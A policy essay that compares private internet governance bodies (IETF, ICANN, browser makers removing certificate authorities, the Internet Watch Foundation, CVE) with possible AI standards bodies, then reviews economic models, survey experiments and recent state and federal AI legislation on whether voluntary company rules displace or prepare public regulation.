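The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It began in 1986 as a meeting of researchers working for the US government, and anyone may now take part. It has no formal members and cannot punish anybody who ignores a standard, but engineers adopt its standards because a computer that doesn't follow them can't communicate with the ones that do. A standard also becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

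Security standards often lack this pull. Attackers can hide the source of a flood of traffic by forging the return address on the data they send. In May 2000 the IETF recommended that networks discard such data before it leaves them. A network that does this pays for the equipment and staff, but the benefit goes to people on other networks, however many networks do the same. Almost two decades later, CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, found that roughly a quarter of the networks it tested still let forged addresses out.

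DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that prevents forged answers when a computer looks up a domain name, has done little better. The IETF published its current version in 2005, and only a small minority of .com domains use it. The signatures help only if domain owners sign and visitors' networks check, so each side can wait for the other.

Web page encryption also spread slowly at first. The IETF standardised it in 1999, but most page visits were still unencrypted in 2015. Two changes then encouraged adoption. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began giving away the necessary certificates, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser started to label unencrypted sites "Not secure". Within a few years about nine visits in ten were encrypted.

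Most AI safety rules resemble the check on forged addresses, because following them, for example by testing a model for longer, doesn't make the model compatible with anything. But AI agents have to connect to other software. OpenAI and Google both adopted the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for linking models to outside tools, within about six months of its release in November 2024. If such a protocol required every agent to identify itself and its developer, that requirement would spread with the protocol, though a rule about how to train a model would not.

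### Why the US government chose a private body for domain names

The internet needs a single list of domain names, because otherwise the same address could lead to different places. In the 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, did much of the work of maintaining it under US government contracts, and one company had a monopoly on registering .com names.

In June 1998 the US Commerce Department published a plan to hand the management of internet domain names to a private non-profit corporation. Businesses wanted competition in selling names, and other countries disliked American control. The department also thought that a private body would adapt faster than a government or a treaty organisation. In a sense, officials were making the same forecast about their own government that founders of private substitutes make. The Internet Corporation for Assigned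 Names and Numbers (ICANN) opened in California that autumn.

ICANN gets its power from contracts. A company that wants to run a domain ending such as .org, or sell names in it, must accept ICANN's terms. Most country endings, such as .uk, fall outside this system. Until 2016, the US Commerce Department had a contract with ICANN that it could have awarded to another organization.

That contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge rejected four states' request to block the change. Ordinary users noticed no difference. To replace the government's threat, ICANN gave a group representing businesses, technical bodies, governments and users the power to reject its budget, remove directors or dismiss the whole board. The group has never dismissed the board, so nobody knows whether that power would work better than the OpenAI board's power did in 2023.

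The disputes since then have mostly been about whether ICANN follows its own rules. The most serious concerned .org, which many charities use. In 2019 ICANN removed the limit on .org prices, although nearly all of the thousands of public comments opposed this. An independent panel later found that ICANN had broken its own transparency rules in doing so. In November 2019 the Internet Society, the nonprofit that controlled .org and also supports the IETF, agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for about $1.1 billion. The sale needed ICANN's consent. After months of deliberation, ICANN refused on 30 April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to. The board might have refused anyway, but here, as in OpenAI's restructuring, a state official who supervises charities seems to have had more influence than the thousands of people who had commented on prices.

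ICANN has avoided using its power for other purposes. In March 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to cut off Russian domains, saying it had to stay neutral. This restraint probably helps it keep the consent of governments that could otherwise set up rival lists. It also makes ICANN a poor model for a body whose job would be to refuse people.

### How browser makers punish a careless certificate authority

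A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real website and not an impostor:

1. The owner of a website applies to a certificate authority, a company or nonprofit that issues certificates.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, then signs a small file that links the name to an encryption key.
3. The website sends this file to each visitor's browser.
4. The browser looks for the signer on a list of authorities that its maker trusts. If the signer isn't there, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

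In general, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. A bank gains little protection by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can trick or break into a careless one. Left to themselves, customers therefore have little reason to pay for a careful authority, just as customers of DNA companies have little reason to pay for screening.

Authorities and browser makers write common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in an association called the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum cannot shut an authority out of the market, but Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft can, because each keeps its own list of trusted authorities. They can also set stricter rules than the Forum does. In 2019 most authorities voted against limiting certificates to about a year, so Apple imposed the limit by itself in 2020 and the authorities complied. Starting in September 2027, Google will allow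 each authority only two active roots, the master keys from which its certificates derive their trust. DigiCert, a large authority, began moving its customers to new roots in November 2026.

Three removals show how this enforcement has developed.

| Authority | What went wrong | When browsers stopped trusting it | What became of the business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DigiNotar (Netherlands) | An intruder issued at least 531 false certificates | Within days of the discovery in August 2011 | Bankrupt in September 2011 |
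| Symantec (United States) | It broke the rules and let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight | In stages, from April to October 2018 | Sold to DigiCert |
| Entrust (United States) | Six years of breaches and unkept promises | For new certificates, from November 2024 | Sold to Sectigo in 2025 |

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports an investigation, done for the Dutch government, of the break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. The intruder got into the outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the damage, but it had missed one for google.com. Somebody used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google, until its existence became public on 28 August.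 The attack reached 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, along with their logs, so nobody could be sure that any DigiNotar certificate was genuine.

DigiNotar had passed its audits, but a gatekeeper's own check detected the attack. Chrome had a built-in record of Google's real certificates and displayed a warning to an Iranian user, who made it public. The Dutch state also had to step in, because its online services used DigiNotar's certificates. A director acting for the state took charge of DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the government time to replace the certificates.

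Symantec was much harder to remove, since its brands had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. In January 2017 somebody posted evidence of questionable Symantec certificates on a public forum. Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017) reports that some covered domains whose owners had never asked for them. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had also known for some time of security problems at organisations that issued certificates on its behalf. Google first proposed August 2017 as the date to begin removing trust, and Mozilla suggested late 2017, but Google settled on April 2018 to avoid breaking too many websites. Symantec's size delayed full removal, but it still came 21 months after the first post.

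Browsers stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust without any known attack. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) cited a pattern of failures over six years and a lack of measurable progress. Entrust had offered new commitments, but Google thought they were too similar to those Entrust had already broken. According to DigiCert, a competitor that was seeking Entrust's customers, Chrome rejected certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November, Apple those after 15 November and Mozilla those after 30 November. Older certificates worked until they expired, so websites had time to switch.

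Such removals have since become fairly routine. Google took the same step against authorities in Taiwan and Hungary in 2025. In July 2026 it told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that seven of its certificates broke a Chrome rule and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional chose not to contest this, according to an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker.

Nobody has counted the attacks that these removals prevented. But the chemical industry's association had expelled nobody for breaking its code by 2000, whereas browser makers shut out one of the largest companies in the market. Three features of the certificate business made this possible. A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so a single browser maker can make a certificate useless by rejecting it. Customers can replace certificates quickly, so removing an authority does little lasting damage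 to anyone else. Evidence of what authorities issue is also public, because since 2018 Chrome has required them to record new certificates in open logs. The logs follow an optional standard that the IETF published in 2013, so this is another case of a gatekeeper making an optional standard compulsory.

An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that Google makes the most popular browser and also runs a certificate authority. Google has published its reasons whenever it has removed a competitor, but no outside body can overrule it. A 2024 EU law limits this power by making browsers recognise certain website certificates from authorities that EU governments have approved. Hundreds of security researchers warned beforehand that this could leave browser makers unable to act against a bad authority.

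### Who could do the same to an AI developer?

A website has to satisfy every browser maker, whereas an AI developer needs only one willing supplier, so refusals are less likely to stop the developer. If four gatekeepers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a careless company, a company that needed all four, as a website does, would have a 94% chance of being stopped. A company that needed only one of the four, as a lab renting computers does, would have a 6% chance.

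| Possible gatekeeper | What it controls | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud providers | Computing power that labs rent | The largest own stakes in leading labs, and some labs build their own data centres |
| Chip makers | The hardware for training | They profit from each sale and can't easily recall a chip |
| App stores | Apps on phones | Users can open the same model on a website, and businesses connect to it directly |
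| Insurers | Cover that customers might demand | Customers don't demand it, and no law does |

Nvidia is the closest to a supplier that labs can't avoid, but Google designs its own chips, and Nvidia's head opposed a federal AI regulator. Cloud providers have more practical control, since they can cut off a customer at any time. But they would have to act together to shut anyone out, and a joint refusal by companies that also compete with the customer would risk an antitrust suit. A law could solve both problems by requiring every provider to refuse developers that lack a certificate, which would make cloud companies the enforcers of a public rule.

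Gatekeepers for AI would also have more trouble getting evidence. A certificate for a domain whose owner never asked for it is plainly wrong, and anyone can find it in a log. AI gatekeepers would have to judge a lab's monitoring or a model's hidden abilities, often from information that only the lab has. They would need auditors or a body such as the planned AI standards authority to tell them whom to refuse. Incident reports would help too, since Entrust lost browsers' trust largely because it had to explain its mistakes in public, year after year.

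Websites may be better placed than any of these suppliers. An agent that books travel or writes software has to use many sites that belong to other companies, and its customers will lose patience if several sites block it. Sites such as banks and code repositories also have a selfish reason to refuse agents from careless developers, because the sites would be the victims, as Hugging Face was. Blocking commercial agents would usefully influence how labs build them, but it would do much less about an agent that breaks in or a model that a lab uses only internally.

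### A hotline founded under threat of prosecution

In 1996 the Metropolitan Police found indecent images of children in online discussion groups that British internet providers carried. The police thought the providers might be committing an offence by publishing the images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our history*. The police wrote to the providers asking them to remove the groups. The Independent's *The list and the hysteria* reported that Demon Internet, the country's largest provider, had declined.

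Talks between the providers, the police and two government departments produced the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) that September. The minister who described it to Parliament in November promised to monitor developments closely (Hansard, 1996). Members of the public would report an image, the foundation would decide whether it was illegal, and the provider would remove it while the police received the details. Providers no longer had to choose between blocking whole discussion groups and risking prosecution.

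The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to child sexual abuse imagery, according to its *IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026). It also added 317,101 images and videos to its list of hashes, digital fingerprints that companies use to recognise a known image when somebody uploads it again. The foundation says Britain hosted over 18% of the world's known abuse imagery in 1996 and hosts less than 1% today. In 2020 a public inquiry into child sexual abuse gave the foundation much of the credit for this fall. But the share only measures where images are hosted, and much of the material is on servers abroad. The number of reports that the foundation confirmed rose by 7% in 2025.

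The foundation also had a problem with accountability. In December 2008 it put a Wikipedia page showing a 1976 album cover on its blocking list, which left many British users unable to edit Wikipedia. It reversed the decision within days after complaints. No court had considered the image, although the list affected most of the country's internet users.

Later laws gave the foundation's methods government backing. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, companies have had to act against illegal content since March 2025, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine those that don't. Its codes recommend hash matching, and some file-sharing services adopted it after Ofcom began enforcement (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom has also signed an agreement on how the foundation will assist it. In November 2026 ministers laid stronger codes before Parliament, which would extend hash matching to pornography services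 and recommend tools that detect new images as well as known ones (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). If Parliament doesn't object, the codes will take effect in February 2027. They cover new images only when users share them publicly, and Ofcom says it has no power to make companies scan people's own devices (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

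The foundation's evidence has influenced AI law more directly. It found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) cites this figure in support of a new offence of making or supplying a model optimised to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers people who adapt a model for this purpose but not ordinary developers. The government also took powers to authorise testers of AI models, who could include AI companies and the foundation, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Without this permission, a company that checked whether its own model could make these images might commit a crime.

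The British providers cooperated because the images were already illegal and the police had named the companies that might be liable. Releasing an AI model without adequate safeguards is not a crime in most places, so an AI standards body can't offer its members the same protection from prosecution.

### The backup plan that a funding scare made public

Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that everyone looking for or fixing a flaw can use the same name for it. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the programme with money from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the funding would run out the next day, and CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension lasted 11 months, under a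 contract worth $57.8 million in all (CADE, *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*).

On 16 April, members of the CVE programme's board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had been planning for about a year in case the government stopped funding the programme. Kent Landfield, an officer of the foundation, called the programme "too important to be vulnerable itself" (Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025).

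The foundation has not taken over the programme. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and removed the expiry date that had caused the panic. A commentator in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* believed the foundation had raised more than enough money to replace the government, and that CISA had campaigned hard to keep control. An amendment to the annual defence bill, planned by June 2026, would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August officials warned Congress that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

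The foundation did not cause the first extension, which came before its launch. It may have made CISA more eager to settle the later contract, though the alarm across the industry would have pushed the agency the same way. A private successor would also have faced the same difficulty as any rival to ICANN. A catalogue is useful because everyone uses the same one, and two lists with different numbers for the same flaw would be worse than one.

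Preparing a replacement in this way takes few resources, and the founders can drop it if the government recovers. People who expect a public AI testing centre to lose its funding could likewise agree in advance on who would take over its tests and records. A frontier lab can't wait in reserve, because it has to keep building larger models to stay near the front.

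## Do private rules prevent public ones or prepare the way for them?

Private rules seem to do both. Most of the evidence comes from environmental policy, and it suggests that a voluntary programme makes people more willing to accept a law that copies it and less willing to support one that goes further. AI law has followed a similar course so far. California and the EU based their rules for frontier models on a kind of document that AI companies were already publishing, while several state proposals that went further failed or lost their strictest parts.

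### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how a voluntary rule can stop a law. Citizens who want a law have to learn about the problem, find one another and out-lobby the firms, all of which costs time and money. Firms can therefore offer a voluntary improvement just large enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The model has three stages:

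1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on it.
2. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to pay for a campaign. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may require further cuts.
3. Firms produce and sell under whatever rules result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to citizens and a campaign for it would cost them 40, so they would gain 60 by campaigning if the industry had done nothing. Suppose also that every 10 of voluntary improvement adds 2 to the total that a campaign could secure. Firms then have to offer 75 to prevent a campaign. Campaigning would bring the total to 115, which leaves citizens with 75 after the cost of 40, so they would gain nothing by it.

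| Cost of a campaign | Citizens' gain from fighting an idle industry | What firms must offer to prevent a campaign | What firms do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 70 | 30 | 37.5 | Regulate themselves |
| 40 | 60 | 75 | Regulate themselves |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | Regulate themselves, to save their own lobbying costs |
| 10 | 90 | 112.5 | Let the law come, since it asks for only 100 |

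When a campaign costs 40, citizens get less protection than the law would have given them (75 against 100), but they are better off than if they had paid to fight for the law (75 against 60). Firms gain too. In the last two rows, making campaigns cheaper leaves citizens worse off, with 90 instead of 100, because firms stop trying to head off the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer campaigns. They also think antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate on voluntary cuts. Some AI executives want to be allowed to coordinate in this way on a slowdown.

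Citizens lose if the voluntary cut weakens their threat to campaign for a law. Suppose every 10 of voluntary improvement took 5 off what a campaign could secure, perhaps because legislators were more willing to listen to firms with a good record. Firms would then need to offer only 40, and citizens would have done better to fight for their 60. Maxwell and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that one side's lobbying hardly changes how well the other's works. Even then, the result can be far from best for society. Millions of citizens each leave the campaigning to others, so the law they would have won is too weak, and self-regulation may be weaker still.

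The model fits some evidence from American industry. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not then regulate fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and emissions fell more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. King and Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did no better than non-members over roughly the same years. Both findings can hold if the threat of a law led the whole industry to cut emissions and the programme itself added little.

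The model assumes that firms cannot reverse a voluntary cut, because they have built it into their factories or their brand, but AI companies can reverse at least some of their commitments. Anthropic made a general promise to pause and withdrew it less than two and a half years later. If a company can drop a safeguard once the campaign for a law has dispersed, citizens who did not join it gave up the law for much less protection than they expected.

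### Why it matters whether a regulator is waiting

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a group of activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a regulator. In this model, the same voluntary rule helps or harms the public depending on whether a government is ready to act.

Without a regulator, activists can only boycott. The option of self-regulation then helps activists and hurts the firm, because a boycott can push the firm to regulate itself. With an active regulator, activists could expect a law if the firm had no way to regulate itself. When the firm does have that option, the regulator waits for the firm to use it, since self-regulation saves the cost of inspectors and paperwork, and the firm takes advantage by delaying.

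The length of the delay follows from the model. Suppose regulation would be worth 10 a year to the government, running it would cost 2 a year, and the government discounts the future at 5% a year. Regulating now is worth 8 a year. Waiting is worth the same if the firm takes five years, on average, to regulate itself, because the benefits lost during the delay equal the savings on running costs. If running the regulation would cost 4 a year, the firm could take about 13 years. The average wait for regulation of either kind is shorter, because the government sometimes regulates first. In the model, each side acts at an unpredictable moment, because the government would always wait if the firm were certain to act soon, and the firm would never act if the government were certain to wait.

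Whether a private institution helps therefore depends on whether its founders are right that government will fail. If they are right, its rules give outsiders protection they would not otherwise have, but if they are wrong, those rules can deprive outsiders of years of protection. The United States in late 2026 looks more like the second case than the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would have guessed. The White House reportedly told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went further, as a regulator waiting for private rules would do. Testing frontier AI systems also takes scarce experts, which makes regulating expensive, and the model predicts the longest delays where regulating costs the most.

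A government can also negotiate a voluntary agreement while threatening to legislate. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) finds that self-regulation makes society better off if the government can only legislate, but worse off if the government settles for an agreement.

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the ideal law would be worth 10 to society, and that the government can raise the chance of passing it by putting in more effort. If a chance of *p* costs 10*p*², the government should aim for 50%, at a cost of 2.5. Now suppose the firm first makes an improvement that is worth 4 to society and costs the firm 0.4. The law would then add only 6, so the government aims for a 30% chance instead. Society still gains on average, because it has the improvement even if the law fails. But if the government wants to negotiate an agreement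 with the firm, the improvement has weakened its threat. If obeying the law would cost the firm 8, the firm would accept an agreement costing up to 4 when the law has a 50% chance. When the chance is 30%, it would accept one costing only about 2.7, including the 0.4 for the improvement.

The White House accord of September 2026 is an agreement of this kind, and most of its signatories had published safety frameworks beforehand. They may have got easier terms as a result, though an administration that disliked regulation would probably have offered easy terms anyway.

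European carmakers made a similar agreement in the late 1990s, when they promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The cars still averaged more than 150 grams that year, and in 2009 the EU passed a binding limit. The agreement may have delayed that limit by a decade, if the EU would otherwise have legislated in 1998. Because the agreement set a number and a date, nobody could dispute that the industry had failed. The White House accord sets dates for hiring auditors but no level of safety for them to check companies against.

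*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) models how the legislature affects the amount firms regulate themselves. A bill needs enough votes to pass, so there is a range of policies that no winning coalition can agree to change, and a firm that regulates itself to the edge of that range is safe from a new law. In Washington the range is wide because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so firms can probably stop Congress with modest promises. A state with one dominant party has a narrower range, which may be one reason California legislated first. Baron also finds that firms substitute between self-regulation and lobbying. When activists make legislators' constituents care about an issue, lobbying becomes more expensive, and firms restrain themselves more.

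### What happened when researchers described a voluntary programme

These models assume that citizens want a law less once firms have acted voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this assumption with voters, government officials and environmental activists affiliated with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. Participants rated their support, from 0 to 100, for strict laws on six environmental issues. One such law was a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, and the voluntary alternative was a lesser step by the companies that use it. The researchers varied how demanding the voluntary measures were ("deep" or "shallow") and, for voters, how many firms took part.

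| Respondents | Support for strict laws | Voluntary programme | Fall in support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 50 | All firms join | 10 to 11 points |
| General public | 50 | Half of firms join | 2 to 3 points |
| Officials | 39 | Deep measures | 11 points |
| Officials | 39 | Shallow measures | 9 points |
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | Deep measures | 20 points |
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | Shallow measures | 14 points |

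The activists' views shifted most, although they had been the keenest on strict laws. This may be because committed campaigners follow an issue closely enough to see a voluntary programme as a real gain. It is more worrying that shallow measures worked nearly as well as deep ones, with about 80% of the effect among officials and 70% among activists. If every firm joined, an industry that only wanted to avoid a law would have little reason to pay for deep measures.

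A law's chance of passing may not fall in proportion to public support, but suppose it also fell by a fifth, from 40% to 32%. If the law would halve a risk, the programme would have to cut that risk by about 6% whenever no law passes to make up for the lost chance. A serious programme could do that, but a shallow one that cut the risk by 2% would leave the public worse off.

Real campaigns are more complicated than these experiments, because opponents of a weak programme would call it a sham and people might believe them. A follow-up, *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tests whether shallow promises provoke such a backlash. If they do, companies would have a reason to choose deeper measures after all.

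Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested two opposite predictions about company practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. People might want a law less because companies seemed to be dealing with the problem already, or they might want one more because the companies' decision showed that the problem was real. Consistent with the second prediction, company announcements could raise support for a law, but the effect depended on people's politics.

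The two studies' results probably differ because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies had already done, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme. If both results are right, private rules pull public opinion towards the level that companies have already accepted, whether the public previously wanted less or more. That would be good in an industry with high private standards and bad in one with low standards. It would also give activists a reason to work on companies first, as many already do because they expect little from legislatures.

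Companies may also come to support public rules. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Lyon and Salant (2013) in which activists force one firm to improve, and that firm then prefers a law that also binds its competitors. American DNA companies behaved similarly when they supported a law requiring all such companies to screen orders.

### Would people react the same way to AI companies?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that 62% of likely US voters preferred government-led AI safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. Support for government-led standards was 61% among Republicans and 67% among Democrats. Voters also preferred a required review of the most capable models to a voluntary one, by 65% to 22%. The survey drew its 1,007 respondents from online panels that anyone can join, so the true error is probably larger than the stated margin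 of 4.2 points.

Few people trust the companies' motives either. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 43% of adults thought AI companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. About half wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute over safety, and 15% wanted companies to have it. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to answer, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. In another survey that spring, by the Annenberg center, nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

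None of these polls measures displacement, because they don't compare people who have heard about a voluntary programme with people who haven't. Nobody seems to have run the Malhotra experiment on AI. The closest evidence in the AI Policy Institute survey is a pair of questions about data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted a local ban. When the alternative came with safety requirements, support for the ban fell to 38%. Offering a moderate option reduced support for the strict one, but the moderate option was still a set of rules and not a company's promise.

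Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran the experiment closest to this question. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Putting the government in charge made a difference of only about 3 points. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred the government, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

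The 3-point gap is much smaller than the 38-point gap in the American poll. People considered that choice alone in the poll but weighed it against others in the experiment. They apparently care more about whether rules put safety first than about who writes them. If so, a private body that looked strict could satisfy many of them, which is the condition for private rules to displace public ones. The experiment didn't test how people would react to a private programme that already existed.

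Private promises may not reduce demand for a law among people who distrust the companies making them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that greater trust in AI companies mostly went with less support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Both studies are correlational, so neither shows how support for regulation would change if a standards body made the companies more trusted.

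A researcher could run a better test cheaply by describing the White House accord to only half of a sample, then asking everyone about a law that required approval before release. It would be worth telling some respondents that six companies had signed and others that Microsoft and Amazon had not, since full participation made such a difference in the environmental experiments.

### How company policies became law

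California's Senate Bill 53 is good evidence that private rules can prepare the way for public ones. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as an industry practice, but not every developer reported enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be compulsory. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and the governor signed the bill in September 2025. The idea therefore went from one company's policy to state law in two years, compared with seventeen for the equivalent step in DNA screening.

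Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, partly because Anthropic and its main competitors already did much of what the bill required. It also argued that without a legal duty, competition might push companies to disclose less. Anthropic was in the same position as the firm in Lyon and Salant's model, which has already paid for a safeguard and wants its competitors to pay for one too.

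The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, also draws heavily on company policies. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the riskiest models to adopt a framework with tiers of capability and matching safeguards, much as the companies' own policies do. But the EU agreed on the underlying legal duty in December 2023, when Anthropic was the only leading lab to have published a full framework. Company policies therefore influenced the content of the EU's rules but had hardly any effect on its decision to regulate. The code also goes further than most company policies, for example by generally expecting developers to use outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

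A law that copies company policy also copies its weaknesses. California's act lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, so it did not prohibit Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause, which the company did less than two months after the act took effect.

### What the companies kept out

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A draft of SB 53 in the summer of 2025 still required outside audits, starting in 2030, but the final act did not. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that also forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The version that Governor Hochul settled on follows California's text closely and has no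 such ban.

In each case, the clauses that survived were close to what the leading companies already did, while those that were dropped would have required them to do something new. Lobbying explains this at least as well as displacement does. Companies had the money and access to fight the stricter clauses whether or not they had published frameworks. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws. But the companies do not all lobby on the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

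The frameworks probably made the lobbying easier, because opponents of a strict bill could point to something that already existed. To separate the effect of the frameworks from that of the lobbying, a researcher would need a state where companies lobbied as hard but had made no promises, and there isn't one.

Anthropic's draft bill is a harder case, because the company has asked for regulation more consistently than its competitors. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

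That test matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is for the biological risk from Anthropic's own models. A rule requiring approval before release would keep such a model off the market until the developer could make its case, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to make the case while the model was on sale. A court could also take longer to decide than the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The draft gives the government much less power than Dario Amodei's proposal that summer for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

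The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Unlike displacement, an override removes public rules directly instead of reducing the demand for them. A company can reasonably argue for it, because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow and even a weak federal power to block models is more than California has. But only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

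Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the text. The reply leaves unclear which state laws the company wants to override. The bill would add to existing state protections if the new text leaves in place every state law stricter than the federal one. If it overrides the stricter laws, Anthropic would have helped California write a law and then helped Congress limit how strict later state laws can be.
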